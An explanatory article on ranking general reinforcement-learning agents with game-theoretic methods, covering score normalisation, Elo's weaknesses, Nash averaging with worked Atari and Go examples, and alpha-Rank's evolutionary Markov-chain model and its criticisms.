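# Alpha-Rank and correlated equilibria for ranking general reinforcement-learning agents

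## Ranking agents by treating evaluation as a game

Game-theoretic evaluation is a family of methods for ranking general agents. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) defines a general agent as any agent, human or learned, that can perform multiple tasks. Testing several such agents on several tasks gives a table of scores. Game-theoretic methods treat this table as the payoffs of a game in which one player picks an agent and an opponent picks a task, and they rank the agents by the game's solution. Most of these methods come from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. They were first applied to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring reward.

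The table, called the score matrix $S$, has one row per agent and one column per task. The cell $S_{ij}$ holds agent $i$'s average score on task $j$. Lanctot, Larson and colleagues state the problem in the same terms in *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026): given a set of agents, a set of tasks and a way to score any agent on any task, rank the agents. The classic example is a suite of more than fifty Atari 2600 games, which Marc Bellemare and colleagues introduced in *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012). Newer benchmarks use the same kind of matrix. For example, *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) starts from an agents-by-tasks matrix with entries between 0 and 1, and takes the plain mean of each row as the agent's benchmark score.

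### What a plain average depends on

A plain mean is reasonable when every task uses the same kind of score, but Atari games don't. The scores below come from *Fast and Data-Efficient Training of Rainbow* (2021). DQN (deep Q-network) is an early agent that learned Atari games with a neural network. Rainbow, which Matteo Hessel and colleagues introduced in *Rainbow* (2017), combines several improvements to DQN. The last two columns are calculated from the first two.

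| Agent | Bowling | Atlantis | Mean of raw scores | Mean with Atlantis in units of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 154.8 | 29,028.1 | 14,591 | 78.9 |
| DQN | 42.4 | 85,950.0 | 42,996 | 25.5 |
| Rainbow | 30.0 | 826,659.5 | 413,345 | 56.3 |

Ranked by raw scores, Rainbow comes first and the human last. Atlantis alone determines this order, because the comparison involves hundreds of thousands of points and the human's fivefold lead over Rainbow at Bowling contributes only about 62. Counting Atlantis scores in units of ten thousand puts the human first, even though nobody's play has changed.

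The usual fix is score normalisation, which converts the scores of different tasks to a common scale before combining them. One way is to divide by a reference score. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026), which tests how well language-model agents learn unfamiliar games, divides each raw score by a reference score for that game, multiplies by 100, and later averages over games. Jordan, Chandak and colleagues (2020) warn in *Evaluating the Performance of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* that when ratios to a reference agent are averaged, changing the reference can change the order. The two games above show this. With the human as reference, the human comes last with an average of 1, behind Rainbow at 14.3 and DQN at 1.6. With Rainbow as reference, the human comes first with 2.6, ahead of Rainbow at 1 and DQN at 0.76.

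Another way, which Bellemare and colleagues set out in *The Arcade Learning Environment*, places each score within a range for its game:

$$z_{ij} = \frac{S_{ij} - r_j^{\min}}{r_j^{\max} - r_j^{\min}}$$

Here someone has to choose the range, such as from a random player to a human, or from the worst tested agent to the best.

Choices of this sort change the rankings on real leaderboards. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) examines SWE-fficiency, a benchmark that scores coding agents by how much faster they make existing software. Its harmonic mean lets a few near-zero results dominate, and the worst ten tasks carry between 58.5 and 82.8 per cent of the score weight. Capping how much one task can lower the score changed six of eight ranks and reversed 8 of the 28 pairwise orders, with the submissions unchanged.

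Putting scores on a common scale doesn't settle which tasks to include in the table. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this problem with three agents whose scores are already comparable. One of the tasks in its example, task 3b, is a minor variant of task 3.

| Agent | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Mean of three | Task 3b | Mean of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
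| A | 89 | 93 | 76 | 86 | 77 | 83.75 |
| B | 85 | 85 | 85 | 85 | 84 | 84.75 |
| C | 79 | 74 | 99 | 84 | 98 | 87.5 |

Adding the variant reverses the whole ranking. This can happen unintentionally, because a suite that grows gradually will hold many versions of whatever is easy to produce, and the mean then favours the agents that do well on them.

Jordan and colleagues write the overall score of an agent in a form that keeps the two problems apart. Leaving aside the randomness of individual runs, it is

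$$y_i = \sum_j q_j \, g(S_{ij}, j)$$

where $g$ puts the scores of task $j$ on the common scale, and the weights $q_j$ are at least zero and add up to one. The Atari table shows what goes wrong with $g$, and the second table what goes wrong with $q$. The plain mean gives each of $n$ tasks the weight $1/n$, so a task that appears twice counts twice. Game-theoretic evaluation is in the first place a proposal for choosing $q$.

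### The two evaluation games

In the agent-versus-task game, two players choose simultaneously. The agent player picks a row $i$ and receives $S_{ij}$, while the task player picks a column $j$ and receives $-S_{ij}$, so the game is zero-sum. The task player looks for tasks on which the agents likely to be picked do badly. Balduzzi and colleagues, who proposed this approach, argue that it makes curating a suite of tasks unnecessary, because easy and redundant tasks no longer bias the result.

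The game, like the mean, requires scores on a common scale. Without one, tasks with large scores dominate the mean, whereas the task player in the game favors tasks with small scores. Given the raw scores for Bowling and Atlantis, the task player picks Bowling every time, because even the best Bowling score is far below the worst Atlantis score. Lanctot and colleagues describe the same effect on 54 Atari games. On raw scores, the task player would put its full weight on Skiing, where every agent scores below −10,000.

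The agent-versus-agent game has no separate tasks. Every player picks an agent, and the payoffs are the results when those agents meet. *α-Rank* (Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2019) uses Go as an example, where the choices are versions of the program AlphaGo and the payoffs are their win rates against one another over many games. Such results can form a cycle. In Go data that Balduzzi and colleagues analysed, an AlphaGo version with a value network beat a version with a policy network in 70 per cent of games, the policy version beat the program Zen in every game, and Zen beat the value version in 60 per cent. Elo, the chess rating system, gives each player one number and predicts results from the differences. It wrongly favoured the policy version over the value version.

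With two players and win rates measured from one half, this game is also zero-sum. In a general-sum game, the payoffs need not cancel. For example, two friends might both gain from going to the same concert and gain nothing from going to different ones. Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Deviation Ratings* that Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard for language models, is most naturally a three-player general-sum game, in which two players each pick a model and a third picks the prompt. The prompt player might favour prompts that are hard or that separate the models well, and neither aim is simply the opposite of what the model players want.

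### Strategies, distributions and the Nash equilibrium

A strategy is one of the choices available to a player. In the game on the three-task table, agent B is one of the agent player's strategies, and task 2 is one of the task player's. A player using a mixed strategy chooses at random with fixed probabilities, for instance agent A with probability 0.6 and agent C with probability 0.4.

A joint distribution gives a probability to every combination of the players' choices. Suppose a fair coin selects agent A and task 1 on heads, and agent C and task 3 on tails. Each of those two pairs then has probability one half, and every other pair has probability zero. A player's marginal distribution gives the probability of each of that player's choices, ignoring what the others choose. Here the agent player's marginal is one half on A and one half on C. The marginals don't show that A always comes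 with task 1. Multiplying them together gives the joint distribution only when the players randomise independently.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of independent mixed strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. To find one in the three-task game, suppose the task player uses only tasks 1 and 3, and picks task 1 with probability $q$. Agent A's expected score is then $89q + 76(1-q) = 76 + 13q$, and agent C's is $79q + 99(1-q) = 99 - 20q$. These are equal at $q = 23/33$, about 0.70, where both are about 85.06. Agent B scores slightly less, 85, whichever of these tasks is picked, so the agent player cannot gain by switching away from a mixture of A and C.

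The same reasoning applies to the task player. If the agent player picks A with probability $p$ and C otherwise, its expected score is $79 + 10p$ on task 1 and $99 - 23p$ on task 3. These are equal at $p = 20/33$, about 0.61, where the score is again 85.06. Task 2 would raise the agent player's score to 85.52, so the task player leaves it out. Neither player can improve by changing strategy, so the search ends here.

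Adding task 3b reversed the order of the means, but it does not change the equilibrium. Against the same mixture of A and C, task 3b yields 85.27, more than tasks 1 and 3 do, so the task player leaves it out as well. Even this small case shows a drawback, because task 2 also has no effect on the result although it is not a copy of another task.

### From a distribution to a ranking

A solution concept is a rule for deciding which outcomes of a game, or which probabilities over outcomes, count as its solution. Nash equilibrium, for example, gives a distribution over outcomes, and ranking the agents from that distribution takes a further step.

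That verdict can be a rating or a ranking. *Game Theoretic Rating in N-player general-sum games with Equilibria* (Marris, Lanctot and colleagues, 2022) defines rating as assigning a number to each element of a set, and ranking as assigning an order, possibly a partial one. Sorting a rating always gives a ranking, with ties where the numbers are equal. The rating can't be recovered from the ranking, because "A, then B, then C" could stand for 86, 85 and 84 or for 86, 12 and 3.

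There are two common ways to get ratings from a distribution. An agent's mass rating is its marginal probability under the solution. Its payoff rating is its expected score, given that the agent player picks it. At a Nash equilibrium of the agent-versus-task game, the players choose independently, so the payoff rating of agent $i$ is $\sum_j S_{ij} q_j$, the weighted average from before with the task player's probabilities as the weights. The ratings for the three agents are as follows.

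| Agent | Plain mean, three tasks | Mass at equilibrium | Expected score at equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 86 | 0.61 | 85.06 |
| B | 85 | 0 | 85.00 |
| C | 84 | 0.39 | 85.06 |

Ranking the agents by probability mass puts A first, C second and B last with zero. Their expected scores give a different ranking, with A and C tied and B 0.06 points behind. All agents with positive probability at a Nash equilibrium have the same expected score, because if one had a higher expected score than another, the agent player would shift probability towards it.

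Mass is harder to interpret as strength than expected score is. In the Go cycle, with win rates as payoffs, the equilibrium puts 0.625 on the value version, 0.25 on Zen and 0.125 on the policy version. Ranking by mass places Zen above the policy version, even though the policy version beat Zen in every game. All three have the same expected score, which seems a more accurate summary of a cycle, though it hides that some of the wins are much more lopsided than others.

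Researchers have proposed three solution concepts for rating agents. In 2018, Balduzzi and colleagues used the Nash equilibrium in a method called Nash averaging, which rates agents by expected score. If a game has several equilibria, the method uses the one with the highest entropy, meaning the most evenly spread. This is tractable for two-player zero-sum games. With more players or general-sum payoffs, Nash equilibria are hard to compute, and a game may have many of them with no obvious way to choose.

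Omidshafiei and colleagues responded in 2019 with alpha-Rank, which replaces the Nash equilibrium with a model of evolving populations. It ranks each strategy by the share of time the model spends on it, a form of probability mass. In 2022, Marris and colleagues proposed using correlated and coarse correlated equilibria, which don't require players to randomise independently, and went back to ranking by expected score.

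The same distribution can be interpreted in more than one way. For example, Jordan and colleagues used the distribution that alpha-Rank produces to weight the environments in their test, then ranked learning algorithms by expected score under those weights.

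## Nash averaging and the Atari agents of 2018

In designing Nash averaging, which rates agents by their expected scores at a Nash equilibrium, Balduzzi and colleagues started from three properties that they wanted an evaluation method to have:

- **Invariance:** adding a redundant copy of an agent or task makes no difference.
- **Continuity:** small changes in the data have only small effects.
- **Interpretability:** the result agrees with intuition in simple cases. They concede that this is hard to formalise.

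A plain mean lacks invariance. In the three-task example, adding a near-copy of task 3 reversed the ranking. Elo also lacks invariance because of how it fits ratings to results.

### Elo on cycles and copies

Elo's predicted probability that player $i$ beats player $j$ is

$$\hat{p}_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(r_j - r_i)/400}}$$

After each game, Elo raises the winner's rating and lowers the loser's, by more when the result is more surprising. If every pair plays equally often, the ratings settle once each player's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. Elo therefore fits only each player's total wins, so many different tables of results lead to the same ratings.

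When agents beat each other in a cycle, their total wins and losses don't show who beats whom. Rock, paper and scissors each win as often as they lose, so Elo rates them equally and predicts even odds for pairings that have a certain winner. In the Go cycle, Elo favoured the wrong side in two of the three pairings, giving the policy version a 59 per cent chance of beating the value version, and the value version a 58 per cent chance of beating Zen.

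Balduzzi and colleagues also extended Elo to multidimensional Elo, which adds a short vector to each player's rating to represent cycles. It correctly predicted the more likely winner in all three Go pairings. But Lanctot and colleagues point out that copies of agents can still distort it.

Adding a copy of one agent can change the ordinary Elo ratings of the others. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each in 90 per cent of games. All three have an Elo rating of 0. When Balduzzi and colleagues added a second copy of C, A's rating fell to −63 and B's rose to 63, because A now had one more opponent that it usually loses to and B had one more that it usually beats.

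Copies of an agent can also distort Elo ratings when there is no cycle. In an example from Lanctot and colleagues, A beats B in 55 per cent of games, B beats C in 52 per cent, and A beats C in 90 per cent. With ten copies of B in the pool, Elo predicts that A beats C only about 63 per cent of the time, because the many close games against copies of B outweigh the games between A and C.

Such distortions matter more when developers build for the rating. Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, simulated models with several separate skills, and at each step added the new model that would get the highest rating. Over 32 trials, selection by Elo led to models that specialised in the skills common among the prompts, while selection by an equilibrium-based rating preserved a broader range of skills. Marris and colleagues note that anyone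 could also deliberately inflate a model's score on Chatbot Arena by submitting many similar prompts that the model handles well.

### How Nash averaging works

For agents that play one another, Nash averaging begins by converting each win rate $p_{ij}$ to log-odds:

$$A_{ij} = \ln \frac{p_{ij}}{1 - p_{ij}}$$

An even match gives 0, and a 90 per cent win rate gives about 2.2 for the winner and −2.2 for the loser. A win rate of 100 per cent gives infinity, so someone has to adjust such entries first. The method then has four steps:

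1. Build a game in which two players each choose a probability mix of agents, $p$ and $q$. One player receives the expected log-odds $p^\top A q$ and the other receives the negative of this.
2. Find the Nash equilibria. Both players have the same options, so neither has an advantage, and an equilibrium mix is one that no agent beats on average.
3. Among the equilibrium mixes, take the one with the highest entropy, $H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$. Call it $p^*$.
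4. Rate agent $i$ by its expected log-odds against that mix, $\sum_j A_{ij}\, p^*_j$.

If one agent has better than even odds against every other, the equilibrium puts all the probability on it. Every other agent's rating is then its log-odds against that agent alone, so games among the weaker agents have no effect. In the cycle of A, B and C, the equilibrium puts one third on each, and all three get a rating of 0. Both results agree with intuition, as Balduzzi and colleagues required.

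Once the second copy of C is added, the players can divide C's third between the two copies in any way and still be in equilibrium, because every opponent faces effectively the same mix. Entropy is highest when each copy gets one sixth. All four ratings are still 0, whereas averaging the log-odds would put A at −0.55 and B at 0.55.

### Why the maximum-entropy choice is unique

A two-player zero-sum game has a value, which is the highest expected payoff that one player can guarantee and the lowest to which the opponent can hold them. A strategy is part of an equilibrium exactly when it guarantees its player this value. Any equilibrium strategy of one player therefore forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy of the other. If two of a player's strategies each guarantee the value, so does any mixture of them.

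The maximum-entropy equilibrium strategy is unique because an equal mixture of two different distributions always has higher entropy than the average of their entropies. If two different equilibrium strategies tied for the highest entropy, their equal mixture would be an equilibrium strategy with even higher entropy, which is a contradiction.

The argument doesn't carry over to general-sum games. Liu and colleagues give the example of driving, where everyone keeping left is an equilibrium and so is everyone keeping right. If one driver follows the left-hand equilibrium and another follows the right-hand one, they crash.

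### Where invariance and continuity fall short

Copies can still affect the ratings even though the choice of equilibrium is unique. When the original game has several equilibria, a copy can change which one has the highest entropy, because the entropy formula counts each copy as a separate option. Liu and colleagues identify this weakness, which can change a ranking. Suppose A and B are evenly matched, and so are C and D. C loses to A by 1 unit of log-odds and to B by 2, while D loses to A by 2 and to B by 0.9. Every mix of A and B is an equilibrium, and the most even one gives each a half. After someone copies A, the most even mix gives one third to each copy of A and one third to B. C's average loss falls from 1.5 to about 1.33 and D's rises from 1.45 to about 1.63, so C moves above D.

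| | Rating of A and B | Rating of C | Rating of D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original agents | 0 | −1.50 | −1.45 |
| With a copy of A | 0 | −1.33 | −1.63 |

Adding the copy of A reverses the order of C and D. The proof by Balduzzi and colleagues shows that dividing A's probability between the copies preserves an equilibrium, but it doesn't account for the possibility that the entropy rule may now select a different one. Copies are harmless when the original equilibrium is unique. Even when there are several equilibria, the problem affects only agents below the top tie. To remedy it, Liu and colleagues use a different measure of entropy that treats copies as a single option.

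Real duplicates are rarely exact. In a 2026 test of ranking methods, Lanctot and colleagues represented clones as agents whose average scores differ slightly from the original's. How a method handles such near-copies depends on its continuity, and Nash averaging is continuous only in a weak sense. If no entry in the table changes by more than $\epsilon$, no agent beats the old equilibrium mix by more than $\epsilon$ on average, but the equilibrium itself and the ratings can still change abruptly.

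Balduzzi and colleagues give an example in which the ratings jump when A and C are almost even. A beats B by about 1.5 units of log-odds, and B beats C by the same margin. If C is very slightly ahead of A, the three form a cycle and all get a rating of 0. If A is very slightly ahead of C, A beats everyone and gets all the probability in the Nash equilibrium, and B's rating drops to about −1.5. So a tiny change in the results between A and C can move B from a tie for first to last place.

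### Agents against tasks

For a score matrix $S$, Balduzzi and colleagues wanted to treat agents and tasks symmetrically. Each of their two players therefore chooses both a mix of agents and a mix of tasks. If one player chooses $p$ and $q$ and the opponent chooses $p'$ and $q'$, the payoff to the first player is

$$p^\top S q' - p'^\top S q$$

This is the score of the player's agents on the opponent's tasks, minus the score of the opponent's agents on the player's tasks. Lanctot and colleagues call it a double game and prove that it reduces to the ordinary agent-versus-task game. One term contains only $p$ and $q'$ and the other only $p'$ and $q$, so the players can treat each term as a separate agent-versus-task game on the same score matrix.

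The maximum-entropy rule likewise splits into one part for agents and one for tasks, because the entropy of two independent choices is the sum of their entropies. Solving the single game with this rule therefore gives the same mixes of agents and tasks as solving the double game. Each agent's rating is its expected score on that mix of tasks, as in the three-task example.

### The Atari re-analysis

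Balduzzi and colleagues applied the method to published scores for 20 agents on 54 Atari games. The agents included DQN and many of its successors, along with a human, a program that acts at random and a program that does nothing. Some agents appeared more than once because the scores came from several papers. Balduzzi and colleagues rescaled each game's scores so that the worst agent had 0 and the best had 1, then found an equilibrium by linear programming, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints.

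Only five agents had positive probability. The table lists them together with one agent that had none.

| Agent | Equilibrium probability | Nash average | Plain mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.328 | 0.354 | 0.470 |
| Rainbow | 0.297 | 0.354 | 0.755 |
| Pop-Art | 0.206 | 0.354 | 0.457 |
| Prioritised replay | 0.135 | 0.354 | 0.529 |
| Distributional DQN | 0.034 | 0.354 | 0.600 |
| Prioritised replay with a dueling network | 0 | 0.214 | 0.590 |

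Rainbow was far ahead of the human by the plain mean, but the two tied for first place with three other agents under Nash averaging. One of those three was Pop-Art, whose plain mean was lower than that of several agents outside the tie.

The task player also used only five games. Double Dunk had a weight of 0.318, Centipede 0.287, Private Eye 0.215 and Asterix 0.133, and Montezuma's Revenge had the small remainder. On most of these games, the typical agent scored far below the best one. The mean rescaled score was 0.074 on Montezuma's Revenge and 0.079 on Private Eye, compared with 0.894 on Pong. Pitfall narrowly missed inclusion because the equilibrium mix of agents scored 0.356 on it, compared with 0.354 on the five chosen games. The 49 unused games had no influence on the Nash averages. Nash averaging relied on similarly few games in later Atari data.

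The rescaling contributes to this selection. When one agent scores far above all the others on a game, dividing by that score leaves the other agents' scores close to zero, which makes the game attractive to the task player.

### What the tie with the human means

The five agents tie because, as in the three-task game, the agent player would shift probability towards any agent with a higher expected score. All agents with positive probability must therefore have the same rating, which is the value of the game, $v$ (0.354 here).

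This makes it easy for very different agents to tie. Suppose one agent scores 1 on 53 games and 0 on the last, while another scores 0 on the 53 games and 1 on the last. The task player puts half its weight on the last game, so both agents get a rating of 0.5, although their mean scores are 0.98 and 0.02. The Atari tie likewise shows only that no agent had a higher expected score than the human on the equilibrium mix of games, not that the human and Rainbow played equally well overall.

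Balduzzi and colleagues didn't establish that their solver had found the maximum-entropy equilibrium, but the human would be in the tie whichever equilibrium it found. Equilibrium strategies in a zero-sum game are interchangeable, so an agent with positive probability in one equilibrium scores exactly $v$ against the task mix of every equilibrium. Only the ratings of agents outside the tie could differ between equilibria.

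They thought their results suggested that agents had not surpassed humans on Atari. In their view, agents appeared to have done so because the suite contained many games that suited agents and few that tested specifically human skills. The tie is consistent with that explanation, but a single game on which the human excelled could have been enough to produce the tie. The finding applies only to the agents of that time. In 2020, Badia and colleagues introduced a newer agent in *Agent57: Outperforming the Atari Human Benchmark*.

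Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that Nash averaging takes control away from the evaluator, who may have good reasons to prefer other weights. This is partly because the method is invariant to copies of a task. Lanctot and colleagues object that an evaluator therefore can't make an important task count for more by including it several times. The method is also adversarial, since it always evaluates agents on the mix of tasks that is worst for them as a group.

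A single equilibrium over all tasks also does not show which agent is best for a particular kind of work. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) addresses this with NashEval, a game-theoretic method whose results depend on the context. Under NashEval, reasoning models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did better in mathematics on RouterBench, a dataset that covers several domains.

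## Alpha-Rank: ranking by a model of evolving populations

Nash averaging relies on properties that only two-player zero-sum games have. Alpha-Rank works for games with any number of players and any payoffs. It models evolving populations and ranks strategies by how much time the populations spend playing them.

### The case against Nash equilibrium

Omidshafiei and colleagues had three objections to using Nash equilibria in general games. First, a game can have several. Second, finding even one is PPAD-complete, so researchers believe that no fast algorithm for it exists. Third, players who keep adjusting their strategies may never reach an equilibrium. Even when two players have only three strategies each, their behaviour can be chaotic. *What preferences can – and cannot – predict in multi-agent online learning* (2026) cites a small game by Lloyd Shapley as one of the first demonstrations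 that learning can fail to reach an equilibrium.

Nash averaging can already handle two-player zero-sum games, where only the last objection applies. That objection matters most to someone who wants to predict how players will behave, which an evaluator with a fixed table of benchmark scores may not need to do.

### From one mutant to a ranking

Alpha-Rank gives each player a population of $m$ individuals. At the start, everyone in a population uses the same strategy, so a single combination of strategies, one per player, describes the whole system. The following steps then repeat:

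1. One individual in one population switches to another strategy at random. This individual is the mutant.
2. Individuals in that population compare payoffs in pairs, and one may copy the other's strategy. Copying is more likely when the other's payoff is higher.
3. Eventually the new strategy either takes over the population or dies out.
4. If it takes over, the system has moved to a new combination of strategies.

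Mutations are so rare that each one either takes over its population or dies out before the next appears. Meanwhile, the members of each other population all use the same strategy, so the payoffs can be read directly from the game's table.

Let $d$ be the payoff of the new strategy minus the payoff of the old one. An individual with the old strategy who meets one with the new strategy copies it with probability $1/(1+e^{-\alpha d})$. The ranking intensity $\alpha$ sets how strongly payoffs influence copying, and at $\alpha = 0$ they have no influence.

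Whenever the number of mutants changes, an increase is $e^{\alpha d}$ times as likely as a decrease. It follows that a single mutant takes over with probability

$$\rho(d) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha d} + e^{-2\alpha d} + \dots + e^{-(m-1)\alpha d}}$$

The denominator is a geometric series, so this simplifies to

$$\rho(d) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{1-e^{-\alpha d}}{1-e^{-\alpha m d}} & \text{if } d \neq 0 \\[2ex] \dfrac{1}{m} & \text{if } d = 0 \end{cases}$$

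With $m = 50$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, a mutant that gains 2 units of payoff has an 18 per cent chance of taking over the population. The chance is 2 per cent for a mutant that gains nothing and about 1 in 100,000 for one that loses 2 units.

The next step is to turn these probabilities into a Markov chain, a random process in which the next state depends only on the current one. The states are the combinations of strategies. If player $k$ has $n_k$ strategies, and combinations $s$ and $s'$ differ in one player's strategy only, the probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$ is

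$$C_{ss'} = \frac{\rho(d)}{\sum_k (n_k - 1)}$$

The denominator is the number of possible mutations, which are all equally likely. At most one player's strategy can change in each step, and the system stays where it is with the remaining probability.

The stationary distribution $\pi$ of this chain satisfies $\pi C = \pi$ and gives the long-run share of time that the chain is in each combination. As long as $\alpha$ and the payoffs are finite, every mutant has some chance of taking over, so the chain can get from any combination to any other and has exactly one stationary distribution. Alpha-Rank sorts the combinations by this share, called their mass. A single agent's mass is the total mass of all the combinations that include it.

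Rock-paper-scissors is the simplest example. Both players have the same options, so one population is enough, and $d$ is the mutant's payoff against the old strategy minus the old strategy's payoff against the mutant. If a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, a Paper mutant in a population of Rock has $d = 2$. Using the values above, it takes over with probability 0.181. Half of all mutants in this population are Paper, so Paper replaces Rock with probability 0.091 per mutation, while Scissors almost never does. Scissors replaces Paper at the same rate, and so does Rock with Scissors. The stationary distribution gives each strategy one third of the mass, because each then gains as much as it loses.

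### Large alpha and the response graph

As $\alpha$ grows, the probability of a takeover approaches 1 for any gain and 0 for any loss, and stays at $1/m$ for a tie. In the limit, the size of the gain or loss no longer matters.

The process is then a random walk on the response graph. This graph has a node for every combination of strategies, and an arrow wherever one player can switch alone without lowering their own payoff. A tie produces arrows in both directions. The walk eventually enters a sink component, a group of combinations where it can follow arrows from any combination to any other, but no arrow leads out of the group. Omidshafiei and colleagues call the random walk inside a sink component a Markov–Conley chain, after the mathematician Charles Conley.

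If a sink component contains just one combination, no player can gain by switching alone, so that combination is a Nash equilibrium in which no player randomises. In rock-paper-scissors, the three strategies form the sink component. *Preference graphs* (2025) traces the use of Markov chains on such graphs back to the economist Cournot in 1838.

The three-task example, in which the task player tries to lower the agents' scores, has two populations and nine combinations of an agent and a task. When agent A faces task 3, the agent player can gain by switching to B or C. When C faces task 3, the task player can gain by switching to task 1 or 2. When C faces task 2, the agent player can gain by switching to A or B, and so on. All nine combinations belong to a single sink component. For large $\alpha$ and $m = 50$, their masses are as follows.

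| Agent | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Total for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.192 | 0.095 | 0.143 | 0.430 |
| B | 0.050 | 0.095 | 0.141 | 0.286 |
| C | 0.047 | 0.095 | 0.142 | 0.284 |

The combination of A and task 1 has the largest mass because only one of the four possible mutations from it, a switch to task 3, can take over. B has slightly more mass than C, although the Nash equilibrium never uses B. On task 3, switching from A to B raises the score from 76 to 85. In the model, this counts as an improvement just as much as switching from A to C, which raises the score to 99. An agent can therefore gain mass because the population passes through it when moving between better agents.

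### How the choice of alpha affects the ranking

At moderate values of $\alpha$, the size of each gain still matters. Omidshafiei and colleagues illustrate this with a biased version of rock-paper-scissors, whose Nash equilibrium puts 1/16 on Rock, 5/8 on Paper and 5/16 on Scissors. One set of payoffs with this equilibrium has Rock beating Scissors by 1, Paper beating Rock by 0.5 and Scissors beating Paper by only 0.1. For $m = 50$, the formula gives these masses:

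| $\alpha$ | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.68 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.67 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

At intermediate values of $\alpha$, Paper leads because Scissors has only a small advantage over it and so replaces it slowly. At $\alpha = 100$, even this small advantage makes takeover nearly certain, and all three strategies tie. Omidshafiei and colleagues consider the tie correct because a mutant can completely displace each strategy. The drawback is that a narrow win counts as much as a large one.

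Whether a given $\alpha$ is large also depends on the scale of the game's payoffs. The formula contains $\alpha$ only in the product $\alpha d$, so multiplying all payoffs by ten has the same effect as multiplying $\alpha$ by ten.

Making $\alpha$ infinite removes this dependence, but if the response graph has several sink components, the walk stays forever in whichever it enters first, so the result depends on the starting point. With a large but finite $\alpha$, rare harmful mutations still connect the components. In Battle of the Sexes, where two people want to spend the evening together but disagree on opera or a movie, alpha-Rank gives half the mass to both choosing opera and half to both choosing the movie.

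That even split comes from the symmetry of the game. Suppose instead that two players get 2 each if both choose X, 1 each if both choose Y, and nothing otherwise. A player then loses 2 by leaving X but only 1 by leaving Y. With $m = 50$ and $\alpha = 1$, a mutant is over $10^{20}$ times as likely to take over from Y as from X, so X gets practically all the mass. If an evaluator instead starts from the infinite limit and gives every harmful switch the same tiny probability, X and Y get half each. So when there are several sink components, these two ways of approximating an infinite $\alpha$ can produce different rankings.

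Omidshafiei and colleagues advise starting with a small $\alpha$ and increasing it exponentially until the ranking settles. *OpenSpiel* (2019), which describes an open-source library of games and algorithms that includes alpha-Rank, also recommends a sufficiently high value. *Self-evolving expertise in complex non-verifiable subject domains* (2025) uses a related model of copying and increases $\alpha$ until the distribution changes by less than 0.001 from one value to the next. *Verification Required* (2026) reports a ranking of language models for a single setting, with $\alpha$ and the population size both at 50. Jordan and colleagues used a damped variant of the chain to compare learning algorithms.

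### How well the graph predicts evolution

Omidshafiei and colleagues justify using the response graph by its connection to the replicator dynamic, a standard continuous-time model of evolution. In this model, a strategy's share of the population grows when its payoff is above the population's average and shrinks when it is below. They prove that every stable long-run outcome of this process contains at least one sink component of the response graph.

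A long-run outcome can contain more than one sink component. Biggar and Shames conjectured in *The Replicator Dynamic, Chain Components and the Response Graph* (2022) that each contains exactly one. Biggar and Papadimitriou disproved this in *Sink equilibria and the attractors of learning in games* (2025) by constructing a two-player game with two sink components but only one long-run outcome. In such a game, alpha-Rank divides its mass between two groups of strategies that the replicator dynamic doesn't keep apart.

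The correspondence does hold for zero-sum games, including the agent-versus-task game, and for potential games, in which a single function tracks every player's gains from switching. The counterexamples therefore concern the general-sum games for which alpha-Rank has the clearest advantage over Nash averaging.

### The tests of 2019

Omidshafiei and colleagues tried the method on several sets of agents. Among seven versions of AlphaGo, the one that combined all three of the program's components received the entire mass. The seven versions formed no cycles, unlike the agents in the Go example with Zen.

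A larger test ranked 56 snapshots from the training of AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. The last snapshot, taken 99.4 per cent of the way through training, came first with a mass of 0.39. Snapshots from 93.9, 98.7 and 94.7 per cent followed with 0.22, 0.19 and 0.14. One from 86.4 per cent came fifth with 0.05, ahead of several later ones. The maximum-entropy Nash equilibrium also favoured late snapshots, though it weighted some differently. Agreement with training time is a fairly weak test, since most sensible ratings would place late snapshots above early ones.

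The soccer agents were harder to rank because their results contained many cycles. The data came from ten agents playing two against two in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Alpha-Rank divided the mass among six of them, with 0.42 for agent C, 0.17 for A, 0.16 for B, 0.14 for G, 0.07 for J and 0.04 for F. The creators of the soccer data had also identified the top three as the strongest.

Kuhn poker, a simplified poker game, was used to test the method with more than two players. Each player had four strategies, numbered 0 to 3. Strategy 0 played at random, and each later one was an approximate best response to the opponents' earlier strategies. With three players there were 64 combinations. The top one, in which the first player used strategy 2 and the others used strategy 3, had a mass of 0.22. The combination in which everyone used strategy 3 came second with 0.14. With four players there were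 256 combinations, and the mass was spread more thinly, with only 0.08 on the top one.

These tests show that alpha-Rank gives plausible results and can handle cycles and multiplayer games. They don't establish that it ranks agents more accurately than other methods, because no independent measure of the true order was available.

### The number of combinations

With $N$ players and $k$ strategies each, the Markov chain has $k^N$ states, one for each combination of strategies. Omidshafiei and colleagues call alpha-Rank tractable because its running time grows with at most the cube of the number of states. Yang, Tutunov and colleagues (2019) object in *αᵅ-Rank* that the number of states grows exponentially with the number of players.

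The dispute is partly about what counts as the input. Alpha-Rank's developers told Yang and colleagues that the input is the full payoff table, which has an entry for every combination. The method is efficient by that standard. Yang and colleagues reply that someone still has to fill in the table. They compare the developers' position to calling the travelling salesman problem easy once somebody has listed every possible route. They also conjecture, but don't prove, that finding the top combination from only a list of players and strategies is NP-hard.

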